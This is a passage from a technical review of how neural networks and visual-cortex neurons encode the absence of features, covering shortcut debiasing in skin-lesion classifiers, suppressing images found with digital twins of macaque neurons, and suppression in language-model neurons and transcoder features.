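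The usual remedy is to penalise the network during training for relying on the patch. The penalty uses a logit's attribution map A and a mask P, which is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. With BCE (binary cross-entropy) as the ordinary training error, the network minimises

L = BCE + 2λ · |A_t · P| / (|P| + 0.00001)

Here, t is the correct class and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The fraction is roughly the average size of the attribution on the patch, and the small constant prevents division by zero when an image has no patch. Hesse and colleagues call this presence debiasing. In the training data, only benign images have patches, so the penalty applies only to the patch's effect on the benign logit. The penalty would be zero for the network in the example above.

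Their own version, presence and absence debiasing, adds the attribution for the other class, t′:

L = BCE + λ · (|A_t · P| + |A_t′ · P|) / (|P| + 0.00001)

For a benign image with a patch, t′ is "malignant", so the penalty also applies when the patch lowers the malignant logit. The first formula has a factor of 2 so that both methods give the penalty a similar total weight.

Hesse and colleagues evaluated each network in three ways: with patches on the benign images (as in training), with no patches, and with patches on the malignant images instead. The table gives the average accuracy over five training runs.

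| Training method | Patches on benign images | No patches | Patches on malignant images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Presence debiasing | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Presence and absence debiasing | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

Without debiasing, the network learned almost nothing except the patch. When no image had a patch, it classified nearly every image as malignant, which is correct for half of a balanced set. When the patches appeared on the malignant images instead, it was almost always wrong.

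Attributions alone make presence debiasing look more successful than it was. The share of the attribution that fell on the patch dropped from 40 to 8 per cent in images with the training bias, and accuracy without patches rose to 0.77. But with patches on the malignant images, the network recognised only 17 per cent of the malignant lesions. Penalising the patch's effect on the malignant output as well raised this to 43 per cent, and overall accuracy rose from 0.41 to 0.59. That rise is much larger than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.03 for both methods. This is good evidence that presence debiasing had left the patch's effect on the malignant output in place.

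### How much of the bias the penalty removes

The two evaluations without the training bias use the same benign images and differ only in whether the malignant images have patches. Adding the patch reduced accuracy on malignant lesions from 88 to 17 per cent after presence debiasing alone, and from 88 to 43 per cent after presence and absence debiasing. Adding absence debiasing therefore reduced the drop by a little over a third. Hesse and colleagues conclude that they removed the bias because their method reached 0.81 on images without patches, the same as a network trained without any patches, but accuracy on those images does not measure how a network responds to a patch.

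The choice of λ also makes the results without patches look better. Hesse and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10,000 and kept the one with the best accuracy on unbiased data. They describe only one evaluation set, so they appear to have used the same images to choose λ and to report the result. The difference between 0.77 and 0.81 is small enough for this to matter. It matters less for the images with inverted patches, because λ was not tuned on them. In practice, someone whose benign images all had patches would have no unbiased data to choose λ with.

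Two repeats gave results in the same direction:

| Repeat | Training method | No patches | Patches on malignant images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in half of the training images | No debiasing | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| | Presence | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| | Presence and absence | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| ViT-B/16 | No debiasing | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| | Presence | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| | Presence and absence | 0.74 | 0.60 |

With the weaker bias, all three methods did about equally well on images without patches, so testing only on those images would have missed almost all of the remaining dependence. The additional term again raised accuracy on images with inverted patches by 18 points. For the transformer, it added only 4 points, little more than the standard deviation in the main experiment.

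Penalising more than one class is not entirely new. As Hesse and colleagues note, Ross and colleagues found in 2017 that computing attributions for several classes made training slightly more stable, but did not connect this to absences. The penalty that Rieger and colleagues used on the ISIC images assigns the patch a score for each output, so it may also restrain the malignant logit. It improved their network slightly on images without patches, from 0.87 to 0.89 on a scale where 1 means every malignant image scores above every benign one. But their test images included no malignant lesion with a patch, so the results cannot show whether a patch would still have suppressed a cancer diagnosis.

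### An independent test on the real patches

No independent replication of the ImageNet or debiasing experiments seems to have appeared. The closest evidence is older and concerns the real patches, which are colour calibration charts. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) trained a VGG16 network, a slightly shallower relative of VGG19, on ISIC images. A patch appeared in 46 per cent of the benign images.

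They then replaced the patches in benign test images with artificial skin, which changed 21.1 per cent of the diagnoses to malignant. When they pasted patches into malignant test images, the share that the network classified as malignant fell from 88.6 to 19.1 per cent. They excluded images in which the patch covered part of the lesion. So a network trained on the real data can miss most cancers when a patch is present, even though only about half of the benign training images had one.

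This confirms that the shortcut is real and dangerous, but does not show that the network encodes an absence. Nauta and colleagues measured the predicted probability of cancer, which falls whether the patch lowers the malignant logit or raises the benign one. Recording both logits before and after the edit would distinguish these cases.

Nauta and colleagues' attempt to remove the shortcut also bears on the debiasing results. They filled in all the patches in the training images with artificial skin and trained the network again, so none of its skin images contained a patch. Pasting a patch into malignant images still lowered the share it recognised as malignant from 83.9 to 51.2 per cent. Filling the same areas with skin had no comparable effect, so the patches caused the fall, not the loss of the skin beneath them. The researchers suggest that the network may respond unreliably to patches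 because they are so unlike its training images.

Some of the loss that remained after presence and absence debiasing may have the same cause. The fall from 88 to 43 per cent is larger than the fall in the retrained VGG16, but the two are not directly comparable because the networks and patches differ. Hesse and colleagues give no accuracy with inverted patches for the network they trained on unbiased images. If that network also recognised only about half of the malignant lesions when patches were added, their method would have removed nearly all of the learned bias, but if it recognised 77 per cent, as it does without patches, much of the bias would remain.

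## Neurons in the visual cortex that particular features suppress

The idea of a preferred stimulus in feature visualization comes from physiologists, some of whom now also look for stimuli that suppress a neuron. Suppression can be easier to recognise in a living neuron than in an image classifier, because a picture can lower the neuron's firing rate below the baseline measured with a blank screen.

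### Searching a digital twin

Physiologists cannot compute how a living neuron's firing rate would change with each pixel, and a monkey will look at no more than about 20,000 pictures in a day. They therefore search a substitute, called a digital twin, which is a network trained to predict one neuron's response to any image:

1. Record the neuron while the animal looks at thousands of pictures.
2. Train the twin to predict the neuron's response to each picture.
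3. Test the twin on pictures that were not part of its training.
4. Search the twin for the images with the highest and lowest predicted responses, by adjusting pixels or by screening a large collection of photographs.
5. Show these images to the animal and check whether the neuron responds as predicted.

A twin often consists of an image network that all the neurons share, called the core, and a small readout for each neuron. The readout learns where the neuron's receptive field is and computes a weighted sum of the core's features there. The weights can be negative, so the readout can represent suppression as the made-up car neuron does, even if the core's features have all passed through a ReLU.

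In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues used a ResNet-50 as the core of the model for one brain area. The readout predicts a response of z + 1 if the weighted sum z is positive and eᶻ otherwise. Sums of 0, −1 and −3 give predicted responses of 1, 0.37 and 0.05. Because the prediction keeps falling as z falls, a search can minimise it directly.

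Earlier experiments had completed the fifth step for most activating images, and those images did produce strong responses in mice and macaques. Hardly anyone had tried it for least activating images.

### Suppressing features in V1 and V4

Karantzas and colleagues studied two areas of the macaque cortex. V1, the primary visual cortex, responds mainly to oriented edges, and V4, a later area, responds to curves, textures and colours. They analysed 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4, with two monkeys for each area. The monkeys kept their eyes on a small spot while 15 images appeared in a row for 120 milliseconds each. The researchers kept a neuron only if its twin's predictions for the test images correlated above 0.4 with the neuron's average responses. This left 443 neurons in V1 (98 per cent) but only 205 in V4 (52 per cent).

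They then gave 1.2 million ImageNet photographs the same overall contrast, ran them through the twins, and measured the skewness of each neuron's predicted responses. Skewness is zero for a symmetrical distribution and high for a neuron that responds strongly to a few photographs and hardly at all to the rest. They called neurons with a skewness below 2 non-sparse and looked for suppressing features only in these, apparently 315 neurons in V1 and 168 in V4. Skewness varies continuously from neuron to neuron, so the threshold is a convenience.

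If nothing in particular suppresses a neuron, its least activating images should have little in common. Karantzas and colleagues tested this with DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgements of image similarity. In V4, each neuron's ten least activating images resembled one another significantly more than they resembled random images. In V1, the same was true for 281 of the 315 neurons, and the most activating images passed the same test for 293. These figures show that both sets of images are consistent, but the study does not give the share of neurons whose exciting and suppressing features clearly differ.

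Simulated cells help interpret the V1 results. The least activating images for an idealised simple cell had the cell's preferred orientation, but with the light and dark stripes shifted, much like the photographic negative that minimisation produces for a linear filter. An idealised complex cell responds to its preferred orientation wherever the stripes fall, and nothing suppresses it. Its least activating images had no common pattern. The real neurons matched neither simulation. Their least activating images differed from their most activating ones in various combinations of orientation, texture and fineness of pattern.

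An image's similarity to a neuron's most and least activating images also helped to predict the neuron's response to it. For non-sparse V4 neurons, this similarity accounted for 23 per cent of the variance in the twin's predictions, compared with 4 per cent when random images replaced both sets. Replacing only the least activating images made similarity a worse predictor for non-sparse neurons but made little difference for sparse ones. Both sets therefore matter for non-sparse neurons, although they leave most of the variance unexplained.

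The only test against recorded responses used the test images, 75 for V1 and 150 for V4. For each neuron, the researchers took the image with the lowest predicted response and looked up the neuron's actual response to it. This response was typically below baseline in non-sparse neurons, but in sparse neurons the image could rank almost anywhere. This confirms that the twins can be used to identify suppressing images, but the animals never saw the extremes from the 1.2 million photographs or the synthesised images. Independently trained twins also predicted extreme responses to those images, but twins trained on the same recordings might make the same errors.

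The researchers repeated much of the analysis in eight mice, with 999 well-predicted neurons from V1 and two neighbouring areas. The twins again had consistent least activating images in all three areas, although the features differed from those in macaques. These images also came from the twins, so the mouse results extend the finding to another species but don't test it more directly.

### The reviewers' objections

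eLife published the reviews of *Dual-feature selectivity* with the replies. One reviewer called the study comprehensive and convincing. The other asked whether the V4 results were valid, given that the twins failed to capture about half of the neurons. Karantzas and colleagues replied that V4 neurons are more complex, that the twins lacked information about what surrounded and preceded each image, and that they had analysed only well-predicted neurons. This reply defends the results for the 205 neurons they kept, but it does not show how common suppressing features are in V4 as a whole, because neurons that are hard to predict may behave differently.

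The same reviewer pointed out that two images with the same total contrast can differ in effective contrast, which is how much contrast they present to a nonlinear cell. A weak response might therefore reflect low effective contrast. The researchers accepted this and weakened their claim, adding that they could not entirely exclude such effects, particularly for suppression. However, low contrast alone would not easily explain responses below the baseline measured with a grey screen.

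The reviewer also noted that physiologists already knew about suppression by particular features, and doubted that the term "dual-feature selectivity" was a major advance. The reviewer was also concerned that nobody had validated the twins on the much larger image collection. The researchers answered all these points by revising the text, without new analyses, and the reviewer accepted the revisions. The lack of validation seems the most serious concern, since the clearest examples of suppressing features come from the larger collection.

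### Baseline firing

Neurons with a higher baseline tended to have less skewed responses, and there is a simple reason to expect this. Firing rates cannot be negative, so a neuron that is silent at rest cannot respond to a suppressing picture by firing less. Take two made-up neurons that receive the same inputs. One feature adds 30 spikes per second and another subtracts 15, but only neuron A fires at rest:

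| Picture | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 20 | 0 |
| Exciting feature | 50 | 30 |
| Suppressing feature | 5 | 0 |
| Both features | 35 | 15 |

If the researcher shows the features separately, the suppression is visible only in neuron A. Neuron B responds to the suppressing feature as it does to a blank screen, even though that feature halves its response to the exciting one. So failing to find images that suppress sparse neurons is weak evidence that nothing suppresses them. Physiologists have long known of such effects in V1, where stripes at right angles to a neuron's preferred orientation can reduce its response to preferred stripes shown at the same time.

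A baseline firing rate acts like a positive bias in an artificial neuron. A ReLU neuron with a positive pre-activation on a blank image can also signal by lowering its output, but one whose output is already zero cannot. The made-up car neuron has a bias of −0.5, so it behaves like neuron B.

For a neuron with a baseline firing rate, comparing its response to a picture with its response to a blank screen is close to the intervention in Hesse and colleagues' definition of an encoded absence. The blank screen is the context, and the experimenter adds the picture to it. The main difference is that a photograph adds many concepts at once, so one photograph does not show which of them lowered the firing rate.

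### Showing monkeys the suppressing images

In *A Tale of Two Tails*, Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026) completed the fifth step for suppressing images, which they call anti-preferred. They recorded from V4 in two macaques through implanted 96-electrode arrays and trained a compact network to predict each neuron's responses. They ran 500,000 photographs through each network and selected the ten with the highest and the ten with the lowest predicted responses (twelve of each for the second monkey). In the next recording session, they showed the monkey these images along with about 750 random photographs.

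The typical neuron responded more strongly to its preferred images than to 98.5 per cent of the random photographs, and more strongly to its anti-preferred images than to only 5.5 per cent of the photographs. The anti-preferred images also lowered firing below the rate during the blank screen after each picture. Part of that difference could be an after-effect, because a neuron may fire more than usual just after suppression ends. But the comparison with random photographs does not depend on the blank screen, and together the two results are much stronger evidence than agreement between twins.

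Two problems with the recordings make the results harder to interpret. The electrodes shifted slightly between sessions, so Gondur and colleagues had to match each model to a neuron by comparing responses to the random photographs. Some electrodes may also have picked up several neurons at once, in which case the exciting and suppressing features might belong to different cells.

Photographs also suppressed the neurons better than synthesised images did, although the two excited them about equally well. The researchers do not establish why. Minimisation may find images that exploit errors in the model, which would be a reason to check synthesised least activating images against photographs.

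### Whether one end predicts the other

If neurons with similar preferred images also had similar anti-preferred images, a neuron's most activating image would also provide information about its anti-preferred image. This holds in a simple model of V1, where the orientation that suppresses a neuron most is always at right angles to the one it prefers, so two neurons that prefer nearly vertical lines both respond least to nearly horizontal ones.

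Gondur and colleagues looked for a relationship between preferred and anti-preferred images in their 219 V4 models. They described the images by 34 visual properties, such as contrast, colour and the presence of curves. For each model, they found the models with the most similar preferred images and those with the most similar anti-preferred images, then counted how many appeared in both groups. The overlap was small, and it changed little when they randomly reassigned the images among the models. They caution that a larger sample of neurons might reveal a relationship. Karantzas and colleagues also saw no consistent opposition between preferred and anti-preferred images, but they judged this by eye.

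Hamblin and colleagues doubted the least activating images of late neurons in InceptionV1 partly because people could not predict them from the most activating ones. In V4, neurons' preferred and anti-preferred images also seem unrelated, but recordings confirm that the anti-preferred images suppress the neurons. A least activating image can therefore show a real suppressor even when people cannot predict it, although it does not follow that such images usually do so in InceptionV1.

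The same feature can affect many neurons, however. Karantzas and colleagues found that an image with an extreme effect on one twin tended to have extreme effects on others in the same area, including twins of another monkey's neurons. A feature that excites one neuron often suppresses another. Karantzas and colleagues suggest that the neurons in an area share a set of features. Hamblin and colleagues attributed a similar overlap in InceptionV1 to interference from superposition. The twins' responses alone cannot rule out this explanation for the cortex.

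### What people learn from anti-preferred images

Gondur and colleagues also tested whether people can use anti-preferred images to predict a neuron's responses. On each trial, volunteer scientists chose which of two images would produce the larger response, then saw the correct answer. They did this for ten V4 models and ten units from a middle layer of ResNet-50, with 100 pairs of images per task. The real V4 responses were too noisy for people to predict, so the results concern models of V4 neurons. Before a task, the participants saw one of four sets of reference images:

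| Reference images | V4 models | ResNet-50 units |
|---|---|---|
| 18 preferred and 18 anti-preferred | Best performance | About as good as preferred only |
| 36 preferred | About the same as no images | About as good as both kinds |
| 36 anti-preferred | About the same as no images | Worse than preferred only |
| None | Learned from feedback alone | Learned from feedback alone |

For the V4 models, participants were right 80.5 per cent of the time on average. Reference images helped them only when they saw both preferred and anti-preferred images, even though the total number of images was the same. For ResNet-50, anti-preferred images added nothing to what people learned from preferred ones.

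This could mean that the ResNet-50 units have no suppressing features that people can recognise, but it could also result from the choice of images. Most of the study's comparisons use activations after the ReLU. If this one did too, many images may have tied at zero, and the "anti-preferred" set may have been a nearly arbitrary selection from them. Borowski and colleagues, who ranked images by activation before the ReLU, did find that low-activation images tended to help.

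Unlike the participants, a trained network did benefit from anti-preferred images of ResNet-50 units. Gondur and colleagues trained small networks to imitate each unit from 2,000 example images. Even for activations after the ReLU, a mixture of preferred and anti-preferred images gave better predictions on new photographs than preferred images alone. Their explanation is that a network trained only on images of dogs may learn small differences between breeds but never learn that a dog detector does not respond to aeroplanes. Low-activation images can therefore improve predictions by showing what does not excite a unit, even if they do not suppress it.

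### Describing both ends in words

In *Letting the neural code speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, to write a detailed caption for each of a neuron's 15 most and 15 least activating images, then summarise what the captions in each set had in common. They instructed the model to describe visual features instead of naming things, for example a glossy dark sphere with a bright highlight instead of an eye.

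To test a description, the researchers used an image generator to make new pictures from it and showed them to the neuron's twin. Because the descriptions were often vague about position and size, they also shifted, rotated and rescaled each picture to find the version with the strongest effect. As a control, they did the same with random photographs. The table gives the percentage of neurons for which the best picture reached the threshold, measured against the twin's responses to natural images. The suppression figures include only non-sparse neurons.

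| Area and description | Threshold | Pictures from the description | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, exciting | Top 5% | 96.1 | 8.8 |
| V4, suppressing | Bottom 5% | 97.6 | 13.3 |
| V4, suppressing | Bottom 1% | 78.9 | 0.0 |
| V1, exciting | Top 5% | 96.1 | 8.1 |
| V1, suppressing | Bottom 10% | 59.5 | 43.8 |
| V1, suppressing | Bottom 5% | 56.6 | 23.5 |
| V1, suppressing | Bottom 1% | 47.8 | 4.0 |

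In V4, the suppressing descriptions worked about as well as the exciting ones. In V1, they seem to have worked very well for about half the neurons and hardly at all for the rest. Four fifths of the neurons that reached the bottom 10 per cent also reached the bottom 1 per cent, which was rare with random photographs. Lad and colleagues suggest that many different patterns may suppress a V1 neuron, so a single description misses most of those patterns, or that words and image generators are too imprecise to specify exact orientations and stripe widths.

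The test shows that a picture matching the description can suppress the twin, but not that every such picture would, or that nothing else does. It also relies on several networks with overlapping training data. ImageNet supplied both the photographs for the search and the training data for the core of the V4 twins, and the captioning model and image generator probably learned from similar pictures. Random photographs scored low, so this overlap cannot explain the whole result. However, no animal has seen the generated pictures.

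### Comparison with artificial networks

Gondur and colleagues argue that image classifiers differ from the visual cortex because most neurons in the classifiers are selective only for features that excite them, not for features that suppress them. They base this partly on skewness. The table gives medians, with the ResNet-50 activations taken after the ReLU. The inferior temporal cortex comes after V4 and helps recognise objects.

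| Cortex | Skewness | ResNet-50 | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 1.17 | Early layer | 0.99 |
| V4 | 0.87 | Middle layer | 2.06 |
| Inferior temporal cortex | 0.69 | Late layer | 4.43 |

The comparison shows that the outputs of late ResNet-50 units are much more skewed than the firing rates of cortical neurons. It does not show that the units lack suppressors, because the ReLU sets negative values to zero, which can itself cause skew. For example, if five images produce pre-activations of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the skewness is zero. After the ReLU, the values are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2 and the skewness is 0.84, although the unit's weights, and therefore the features that suppress it, are the same.

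To test whether ResNet-50 units and V4 neurons are alike at the lower ends of their response ranges, Gondur and colleagues predicted V4 responses from weighted sums of the units' activations. Predictions were worse with activations from before the ReLU than from after it, although the pre-ReLU activations contain more information. The difference almost disappeared when the researchers let the units mix before a further ReLU. This suggests that ResNet-50 has useful features, but that its units pair exciting and suppressing features differently from V4 neurons. A twin can make a new pair by giving one unit a positive weight and another a negative weight.

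They also measured how much the lower end contributes to recognising objects. When they kept only responses above a threshold, they needed 2.5 times as many V4 models to reach the same accuracy. For ResNet-50 units before the ReLU, the ratio was 1.6. They interpret the smaller ratio as a sign that the suppressing features of these units carry little information about which object is present. But removing the lower end still increased the number of units needed, which suggests that it carries some useful information, even if the network's own ReLUs may then discard some of it.

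None of these experiments measures how often neurons in an image classifier encode absences, because the twins learned their readouts from recordings of living cells. The recordings also don't show what causes the suppression. A picture may activate cells that directly inhibit the neuron, or it may silence earlier cells that normally excite it. Researchers have a detailed model of how opposing signals combine in the fly's motion-sensitive neurons, but no comparable model for most V4 neurons. Maps of the connections in mouse visual cortex show that inhibitory cells target particular groups of neurons, which is consistent with suppression by specific features. Karantzas and colleagues hope to combine such maps with recordings from the same cells, which would give physiologists some of the information that an artificial network's weights already provide.

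## Most activating text as an explanation of language-model features

Researchers usually explain a neuron in a language model by collecting the passages that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. If the passages are all legal clauses, the label is "legal clauses". Like the usual reading of a most activating image, this label depends on the assumption that a high activation means something is present, and it leaves out whatever lowers the activation.

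A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its results. Most studies of neurons examine those in the MLP (multilayer perceptron) in each layer. An MLP neuron uses its input weights to compute an activation from the residual stream, then multiplies its output weights by that activation and adds the result to the stream.

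### Labels written by another model

*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) traces automatic labelling of language-model neurons to Bills and colleagues, who in 2023 had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They gave GPT-4 passages that strongly activated a neuron, and it wrote a short description of what the neuron seemed to detect. To score a description, they had a language model use it to predict the neuron's activation on each token of some text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Only about 1,000 neurons, or 0.3 per cent, had descriptions that scored 0.8 or more.

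This test can detect suppression, but only if the text contains the suppressor. Suppose a neuron responds to "bank" unless "river" comes before it. A model given the label "mentions of banks" will wrongly predict a high activation on "river bank", which lowers the label's score. If all the test passages come from the neuron's highest activations, none of them will mention a river bank and the label will look correct. Feldhus and Kopf also warn that a high score may partly reflect the predicting model's skill at finding patterns.

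### Searching for text instead of pixels

Researchers can also synthesise the most activating text, but ordinary gradient ascent doesn't work on tokens. It changes an input in small steps, such as making a pixel slightly brighter, and there are no small steps between "cat" and "dog". Gradient ascent can instead adjust a token's embedding, the list of numbers the model converts it into. But the result usually doesn't match any token, and the nearest real token may activate the neuron far less.

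Prompt optimisation keeps real tokens throughout and uses the gradient only to suggest replacements:

1. Start with a short passage.
2. At each position, use the gradient to estimate how much every other token would raise the activation.
3. Run the model on some of the most promising replacements, because replacing a token is a large change and the estimates are often wrong.
4. Keep the best passages and repeat.

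Without a further constraint, the search tends to produce gibberish, much as an unconstrained search for images produces static. To avoid this, a 2024 method called "fluent dreaming" also favoured text to which the language model assigned a high probability. It kept a range of passages, from the most activating to the most fluent. Favouring fluent text serves the same purpose as penalising unnatural images. As with images, the search doesn't show what suppresses the neuron, because it removes anything that does.

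### Why sparse-autoencoder features stop at zero

Because single neurons are often polysemantic, many researchers label the features of sparse autoencoders instead. The autoencoder's encoder converts a layer's activations x into a much longer list of feature activations f, most of them zero, and its decoder reconstructs x from f. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give the encoder as

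f = g(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

where W_enc contains the encoder's weights, b_pre and b_enc are biases, and g is traditionally a ReLU. As with a neuron after the ReLU, a strongly suppressed feature therefore has the same activation, zero, as one that the input barely affects, and its least activating passages are an arbitrary selection.

The encoder's weights can be negative, so part of an input can still lower a feature from a positive value to zero. Ranking passages by the value before the ReLU would also show suppression below zero, but Hamblin and colleagues' objection to least activating images would then apply.

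### A "can't answer" feature that is on by default

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a clear case of such suppression in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder and learns to reproduce the outputs of the MLPs using sparse features. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph, which shows how strongly the active features raise or lower one another and the output.

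The model answered "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it apologised and said it could find no record of a sports figure with that name.

A group of "can't answer" features promoted the apology. These features are active when the assistant questions a user's premise or states that it lacks information. Features that respond to almost any conversation between a user and an assistant excite them directly, so they are on by default. Features for unfamiliar names excite them further, while features for known names and known answers inhibit them. With made-up numbers, one such feature might work like this:

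| Input | From the conversation format | From an unfamiliar name | From a known name | Sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about Batkin | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Question about Jordan | 2 | 0 | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| Encyclopaedia article about rain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The positive potential comes from the conversation format. Within a conversation, the feature stays on unless something turns it off, as the black-and-white neuron does.

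The top passages would show an assistant declining to answer. The label "the assistant cannot answer" would be accurate, but it would suggest that the model detects a gap in its knowledge. The negative inputs suggest that the model instead detects when a name is familiar, and otherwise declines by default. The top passages do not show this, and neither do the inactive ones, because the question about Jordan and the article about rain both have an activation of zero.

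The researchers tested this account by changing the features' activations. When they boosted the known-name and known-answer features in the question about Batkin, the "can't answer" features became less active and the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. This test comes closer to Hesse and colleagues' definition of an encoded absence than comparing the two questions does, because replacing Batkin with Jordan also removes the unfamiliar name. When the researchers inhibited the known-answer features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical".

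The account also predicts that a familiar name may turn off the "can't answer" features even when the model lacks the answer, leading it to give a wrong one. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named one he did not write. The known-answer features were weakly active, and when the researchers inhibited them strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and interventions often needed changes much larger than the features' normal activations to work. The transcoder also only approximates the model. The evidence for the suppression is good, but suppression explains only part of what determines whether the model answers.

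The graphs normally include only active features, so the graph for a known name omits any feature that the name has suppressed. The researchers found the "can't answer" features by comparing prompts with known and unknown names, and then added the inactive ones to the analysis. They had no general way to find the important ones among tens of millions of inactive features. Keeping only connections between features that are often active together would remove much of the interference from superposition, but it would also remove this kind of inhibition, because two features are never active together if one always suppresses the other.

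### Gated neurons with positive and negative activations

Neurons in most recent language models can have large negative activations as well as positive ones. These gated neurons have two sets of input weights, which produce a gate value g and a linear input value i. In one common version, the activation is

a = Swish(g) × i, where Swish(g) = g/(1 + e⁻ᵍ)

Swish resembles a ReLU but is slightly negative when the gate g is negative, so the activation can be positive or negative for either sign of g.

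*GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a tool that shows the strongest text examples for each combination of signs. Gerstner and Schütze used it to examine neuron 9634 in the last layer of OLMo-7B. This neuron's output weights point towards the token "again", so a positive activation makes "again" more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The numbers in the table are made up to illustrate the formula, but the last column gives what they found.

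| Gate value | Input value | Activation | Strongest text examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 | No obvious pattern |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 | The next word is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead" |
| −1 | 2 | −0.5 | No obvious pattern |
| −1 | −2 | 0.5 | "Again" is a likely next word, for example after "once" |

The most activating passages come from the first row and would suggest no label. The least activating ones come from the second row, which accounts for 67.7 per cent of the neuron's activations. The clear connection with "again" appears only in the last row, which accounts for 17.3 per cent and has weak positive activations. Searching for both the highest and the lowest activations would therefore still miss this connection.

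The same neuron can also encode the absence of a concept in one context and its presence in another. Both sets of input weights point away from "again", so evidence for "again" lowers both g and i. If it lowers each by 1 and both start at 2, the activation falls from 3.5 to 0.7, so the neuron encodes the absence of that evidence. If both start at −0.5, the activation rises from 0.09 to 0.41, so the neuron encodes its presence.

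Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe another neuron in OLMo-7B that closely resembles the construction in Hesse and colleagues' proof. Judging by its weights, evidence for words like "today" and "nowadays" excites it, and evidence for "these" inhibits it. When active, it promotes "these", which makes sense where "these days" would fit. They chose their examples because they were easy to interpret, and all are in the model's last few layers, so the examples do not show how common such neurons are.

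### Suppressing an output word

In language-model research, a "suppression neuron" is one whose output weights lower the probability of certain tokens. The name refers to the neuron's effect on the output, not to what lowers its own activation. Gerstner and Schütze also define depletion neurons, which detect a direction in the residual stream and then reduce it. A simple depletion neuron might respond to the presence of evidence that the next word is "review", yet make "review" less likely. By contrast, known names suppress the "can't answer" feature, but the feature itself makes an apology more likely.

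In all 12 models studied, the typical similarity between a neuron's linear input weights and its output weights was positive in early layers and negative in the last ones. Neurons in the last layers therefore tend to reduce what they detect. This is evidence about their outputs, and it would be a mistake to count them as encoding absences.

### Labels for both signs and for weaker activations

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) labels gated neurons from their weights. Its method, ROTATE, splits a neuron's weights into components that each align strongly with a small set of tokens. A language model describes the components using their tokens and some activating text, then combines the descriptions into one label for the neuron's positive activations and another for its negative ones. This worked best of four ways of combining the descriptions.

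They tested ROTATE's labels on 150 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, was given a passage that activated the neuron and chose which of two labels better explained the activation. Against labels that an earlier project had optimised on top passages, ROTATE won 63 to 69 per cent of comparisons for passages ranked 100 to 500. Against a simpler method that combined the top 20 passages with tokens from the weights, ROTATE nearly tied on the top 100 passages but did better on those ranked 100 to 500. As in Oikarinen and Weng's work on image classifiers, labels based on the top inputs became less reliable for lower-ranked inputs.

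However, rank 500 is still very near the top in a collection of millions of tokens, so this does not test the full range of activations. The judge also saw only passages that activated the neuron, so the test did not check whether a label predicts when the neuron will be inactive. In a separate test of individual components, Avrahamy and colleagues counted a description as correct only if matching text activated the neuron more than unrelated text did, so an accurate description of a suppressor would fail.

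### Tracing circuits through neurons

Arora and colleagues tested whether researchers need sparse-autoencoder features to trace circuits. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to subjects, for example by preferring "are" to "is" after "The parents". They scored each neuron by its effect on the difference between the two verbs' logits, kept the highest-scoring neurons and set the rest to their average activations. With a better attribution method than earlier work used, about 200 MLP neurons preserved almost all of the difference and did about as well as sparse-autoencoder features. Using ordinary neurons also avoids the errors an autoencoder makes when it reconstructs a layer.

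In this method, the score compares the neuron's activation v on a sentence x with its activation on a paired sentence x′:

score = (v(x) − v(x′)) × slope

The slope measures how much the logit difference changes with the neuron's activation. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 0 on "The parents" and 3 on "The parent", and its slope is −0.5. Its score is (0 − 3) × (−0.5) = 1.5, so the neuron's inactivity counts as support for "are". When text has no natural pair, Arora and colleagues compare the activation with zero. The score is then 0 × (−0.5) = 0, which leaves out the inactive neuron's contribution. A circuit can therefore show the effect of an absence if the comparison sentence contains what is missing.

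Hesse and colleagues suggest that non-target attribution could reveal which concepts inhibit a language model's next-token predictions, but they tested it only on image classifiers. The work on language models shows individual cases of suppression and ways to trace it, but does not measure how many neurons or features encode absences.
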